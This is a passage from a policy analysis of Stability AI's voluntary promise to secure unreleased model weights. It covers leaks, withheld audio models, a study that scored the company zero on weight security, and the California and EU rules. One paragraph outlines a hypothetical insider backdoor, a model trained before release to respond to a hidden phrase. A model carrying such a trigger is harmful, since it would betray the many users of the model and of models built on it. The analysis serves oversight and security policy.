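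Stable Diffusion 3 followed this pattern as a family, but the Medium version had no public hosted period of its own, and Stability didn't announce a preview of 3.5 Large before publishing it. The company could reasonably argue that it already knew the risks from six months of running a similar model on its own services. By that reasoning, phased deployment applies to new kinds of model and not to each new version, which leaves a gap because a new version can have abilities that the old one lacked.

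### Later models and later leaks

Stability's more recent releases are mainly audio models, and it has published the smaller ones. In summer 2024 it released Stable Audio Open, which generates short samples, a few months after telling NTIA that open audio models would come "in due course". In May 2025 it released Stable Audio Open Small, which runs on smartphones.

Stable Audio 3.0, from 2026, shows the division most clearly. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks* lists four models:

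| Model | Parameters | Longest track | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small SFX (sound effects) | 459 million | 2 minutes | Public |
| Small | 459 million | 2 minutes | Public |
| Medium | 1.4 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Public |
| Large | 2.7 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Not public |

Customers can use Large through Stability's API or a partner, fal.ai. Companies with an enterprise licence can also run it on their own machines, so its weights, though not public, may be on computers that Stability doesn't control. As with SDXL 0.9, Stability then relies on a contract to stop recipients from passing the weights on. It has more leverage over a paying customer than over an anonymous downloader, but the weights' security still depends on the customer's staff and systems.

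Stability appears to have kept Large back for commercial reasons. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reported that Stability built Large for music platforms and other applications that generate audio in high volume, and those customers are the most able to pay. Copyright may become another reason. The Decoder noted that a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, agreeing that training data can remain inside a model's weights. OpenAI has appealed. If other courts agree, record companies that license their catalogues for training may want more control over where the weights go. So far this has not stopped Stability from publishing models, since it says it trained all four versions of Stable Audio 3.0 on licensed data.

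Universal, Sony and Warner licensed their catalogues to Stability as part of the August 2026 funding deal. By October, the company had launched three new audio models and a music-editing program, according to 24matins, which did not report whether the models' weights were open.

There is no known public report of Stability's unreleased weights leaking after September 2023. For Stable Diffusion 3, this is fairly good evidence that the files did not spread widely. The large version was available only through hosted services for six months, while many hobbyists wanted to run it at home. The SDXL 0.9 weights, by comparison, had leaked within weeks of reaching researchers. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against quiet theft, because a rival company or a government that copied the weights would have little reason to post them online, and the White House commitments did not require Stability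 to tell the public about a breach.

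## Does a promise to protect unreleased weights mean much for a firm that publishes them?

Nobody appears to have argued in print about what the weight-security commitment means for companies that publish their models. Except where a source is named, the arguments on both sides are inferences from the commitment's wording and Stability's conduct. The promise seems to matter least for a model the company is about to publish and most for one it never publishes.

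### Why it might mean little

Someone who steals weights from a closed developer gets something the public may never have. The people who got Stability AI's SDXL 0.9 from the leak were only about three weeks ahead of everyone else. Even Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was released within four months of the company first announcing the model family. A head start like that could matter if a model was far ahead of anything already available, or could do serious damage quickly. If an image model is only somewhat better than the last one, an attacker loses little by waiting for its release.

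Stability also had commercial reasons to guard its weights. It sells hosted access and enterprise licences, and customers have less reason to pay if the files circulate for free. Almost a year before it signed, it complained that the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a leak of its intellectual property. If the company would have restricted access anyway, signing did not change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt about all the signatories. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether signing led them to act differently.

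But self-interest gives a company little reason to spend money guarding a model it will soon give away. A company running out of money, as Stability reportedly was in 2024, may also cut its security budget. A precise promise could set a minimum level of security in both cases.

The commitment to secure model weights is vague enough that a company can decide modest protection is "appropriately secure" for files it plans to publish next month. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first round of promises, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman criticised a different commitment, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. He said its wording was also so vague that a scheme could leave out many problems with models and still arguably comply.

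### Why it might still matter

Stability does not publish the weights of all its models. It kept Stable Diffusion 3 Large and Ultra on hosted services, and it has held back the largest Stable Audio 3.0 model. A leak would permanently end its control of these models, just as it would for a closed developer. The promise covers any of them that were more powerful than Stability's previous best, for as long as they stay private.

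A leak also takes away a company's choice to delay, change or drop a model before publishing it, as happened to Stability with SDXL 0.9. The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists initially withholding weights from public download among the ways to reduce risk. This works only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

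Unfinished weights may be more dangerous than finished ones. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they add some safeguards late. In its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI wrote that it tests models for harmful abilities and, if it finds any, fine-tunes the model to remove them before release. A checkpoint stolen before that fine-tuning would still have those abilities.

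However, the report gives no example of this. Stability said it had tested all its models for signs that they could produce child sexual abuse material, using prompts about adult nudity and sex as a proxy, and found no problems. It also worked with a UK police unit to test Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and they could not get the model to produce such material. An early checkpoint would have learned from the same filtered data as the finished model. Since people can fine-tune the safeguards out of published weights, a stolen checkpoint would mainly save an abuser that work.

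Tampering is a bigger worry for an open developer than for a closed one. Someone with access to the weights could alter them just before release, for example by training the model to respond to a hidden phrase. A closed developer that discovered this could replace the file on its own servers, but an open developer could only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Models built on the altered version might also inherit the fault, and many people have built models on SDXL. The danger is hypothetical, and the White House commitment addresses it only indirectly. Limiting access and looking for insider threats would make tampering less likely, but the only harm named in the text is "unsanctioned release".

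### A score of zero

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough public check on the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

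Three of the indicators concern weights. A company passes the first if it describes security controls that specifically protect its weights, but general cloud security is not enough. The second requires a programme for detecting insider threats to its models or AI services. The third requires the company to give access to the weights only to authorised staff who need it for their jobs.

The scorers applied these tests strictly. Cohere had said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, but it failed the third test because this statement was not specific to weights. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but it failed because it gave no evidence of having done so. For Stability, the scorers wrote "No relevant evidence found" beside all three tests.

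Stability therefore scored 0% on weight security. Overall it scored 36.7%, compared with an average of 53.3%. The study's text lists ten other companies with zero on weight security: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. But the detailed tables give Palantir full marks, because the scorers did not think it developed frontier models, which leaves nine. This discrepancy seems to explain why the paper reports two different averages for the commitment. The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17%) without Palantir's three points, and 11 (22.9%) with them.

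Palantir was not the only company to pass by default. Companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images passed all four watermarking indicators, since they had nothing to mark. Open-weights developers got no similar credit for weight security, even though the scorers assessed Stability on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights had been public for two months by the cut-off date. Stability's overall score depends on how one treats the three indicators:

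| Weight-security indicators | Stability's overall score |
|---|---|
| Failed, as in the study | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Left out | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
| Passed by default | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |

Giving Stability a pass by default on the weight-security indicators would be too generous, because it had unreleased weights to protect until it published Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024, and it had never published Stable Diffusion 3 Large. Leaving the indicators out is more reasonable if the study is only about a model that is already public, but it makes little difference to the comparison. Leaving them out for every company raises the average to 56.7%, and Stability is still 16 points below it.

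Some of Stability's other scores are debatable too. It lost a point for not watermarking audio, although its flagship model makes only images. Amazon passed the same indicator because its flagship had no audio. On the other hand, Stability passed the image indicator because it attaches labels to images made through its API, even though the company acknowledges in its transparency report that its openly released models don't.

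Stability scored zero because the scorers found no public statement from the company that met their criteria, which does not show that its weights were insecure. The commitment did not require such statements, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its promise but chosen not to publish evidence, perhaps for security reasons.

The need for secrecy only partly excuses Stability's silence. At least one company met each of the three indicators, which the researchers took as a sign that others could safely say more. Microsoft had disclosed that it logs requests for access to its AI technology and looks for anomalies. Confirming that only certain staff can open the files would give a thief little help. But Stability's silence was not unusual. Apart from Palantir, only Anthropic passed the insider-threat test, and OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, failed it.

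### What Stability has disclosed

In November 2026, Stability AI's *Stable Safety* page had nothing on how the company stores unreleased weights, who can access them or how it would detect an insider threat. The page's first commitment is to release models with their parameters so that researchers and authorities can examine them. The other commitments resemble the safeguards in the company's policy papers, such as licence terms and content filters.

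The web version of the transparency report doesn't mention these things either. It describes how Stability filters data, tests models, moderates its services and trains staff to report abuse material, and records 13 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Because the report is about harmful content, the omission is weak evidence of how the company guards its weights, but the report does show that Stability can describe internal procedures and give figures when it wants to. The company also said it was carrying out internal audits and updating its risk management, but didn't say whether either covered weights.

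Wang and colleagues name eight other signatories that had published explanations of how they were meeting the White House commitments: all seven companies from the July round, and Salesforce from the September round. Because the explanations were public, the researchers could check the companies' claims, and they sometimes disagreed with them.

### California and the EU

Two later sets of rules, California's SB 53 and the EU code, deal with the same problem in more detail. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The table compares the two with the 2023 promise.

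| | White House promise | SB 53 | EU code, security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than the company's own best | More than 10²⁶ training operations, from a developer with revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, unless weaker than a downloadable model |
| End of protection | Release, which the text does not define | Release, which the text does not define | Public download or secure deletion |
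| Tampering | Not mentioned | Covers unauthorised modification | Covers sabotage |
| Disclosure of security measures | None required | Published framework, with redactions allowed | Report to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where necessary |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary, but supports binding duties |

The White House left open whether weights that a developer has given only to approved researchers still need protecting. Under the EU code they do, because its protections last until the weights are "publicly available for download". SB 53 implies the same, though less clearly, because its definition of deploying a model excludes giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Under either approach, a release like that of SDXL 0.9 would probably not have ended the developer's duties.

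The code is also far more specific about security. Developers must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the files, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They must run background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change the weights, and look for signs of tampering in the training data. They can use different measures if those achieve the same aims. The White House commitment covers most of these requirements only in general terms.

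The EU code exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. The White House instead compared a model with its developer's previous best, so Stability could owe protection to a model even if a rival had already published a better one. The EU exemption applies the argument from marginal risk and makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a weaker model. It makes less sense for tampering, because a mediocre model can still have many users, all of whom could download an altered copy.

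Neither set of rules is likely to reach Stability. As an analysis for the California State Assembly noted, SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. These are developers that pass both the computing and the revenue tests. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer or share its owner, so a takeover by a large record company could bring Stability above $500 million, but it would still have to pass the computing test.

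Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is very unlikely to have come close to even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of data, that it processes. Using that rule as a rough guide, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion parameters, would have to process about 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. At around 4,000 tokens for a large image, that is 50 billion images. California's threshold is ten times higher.

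The people who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories to the code included two other developers of image models, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, but not Stability. Its absence does not put Stability in breach of anything, because developers can meet their duties under the AI Act in other ways and the weight-security duties apply only to systemic-risk models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

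California may widen its law, SB 53. The legislature said in it that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

### The promise after 2025

The promise survived the change of administration in 2025, but it was only meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. SB 53 and the AI Act both deal with weight security, so Stability could argue that its promise has expired. That argument is weak if neither law requires Stability to secure its weights, because nothing would then replace the promise. Stability could answer that lawmakers had considered the issue and chosen to leave smaller developers out. The White House text does not resolve the question, and no one is responsible for deciding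 it.

In practice, the promise now depends on whether Stability still considers itself bound by it. The company is not known to have withdrawn it. But its safety page, which lists partnerships with Thorn, the Internet Watch Foundation and several other child-safety groups, does not mention the White House commitments.
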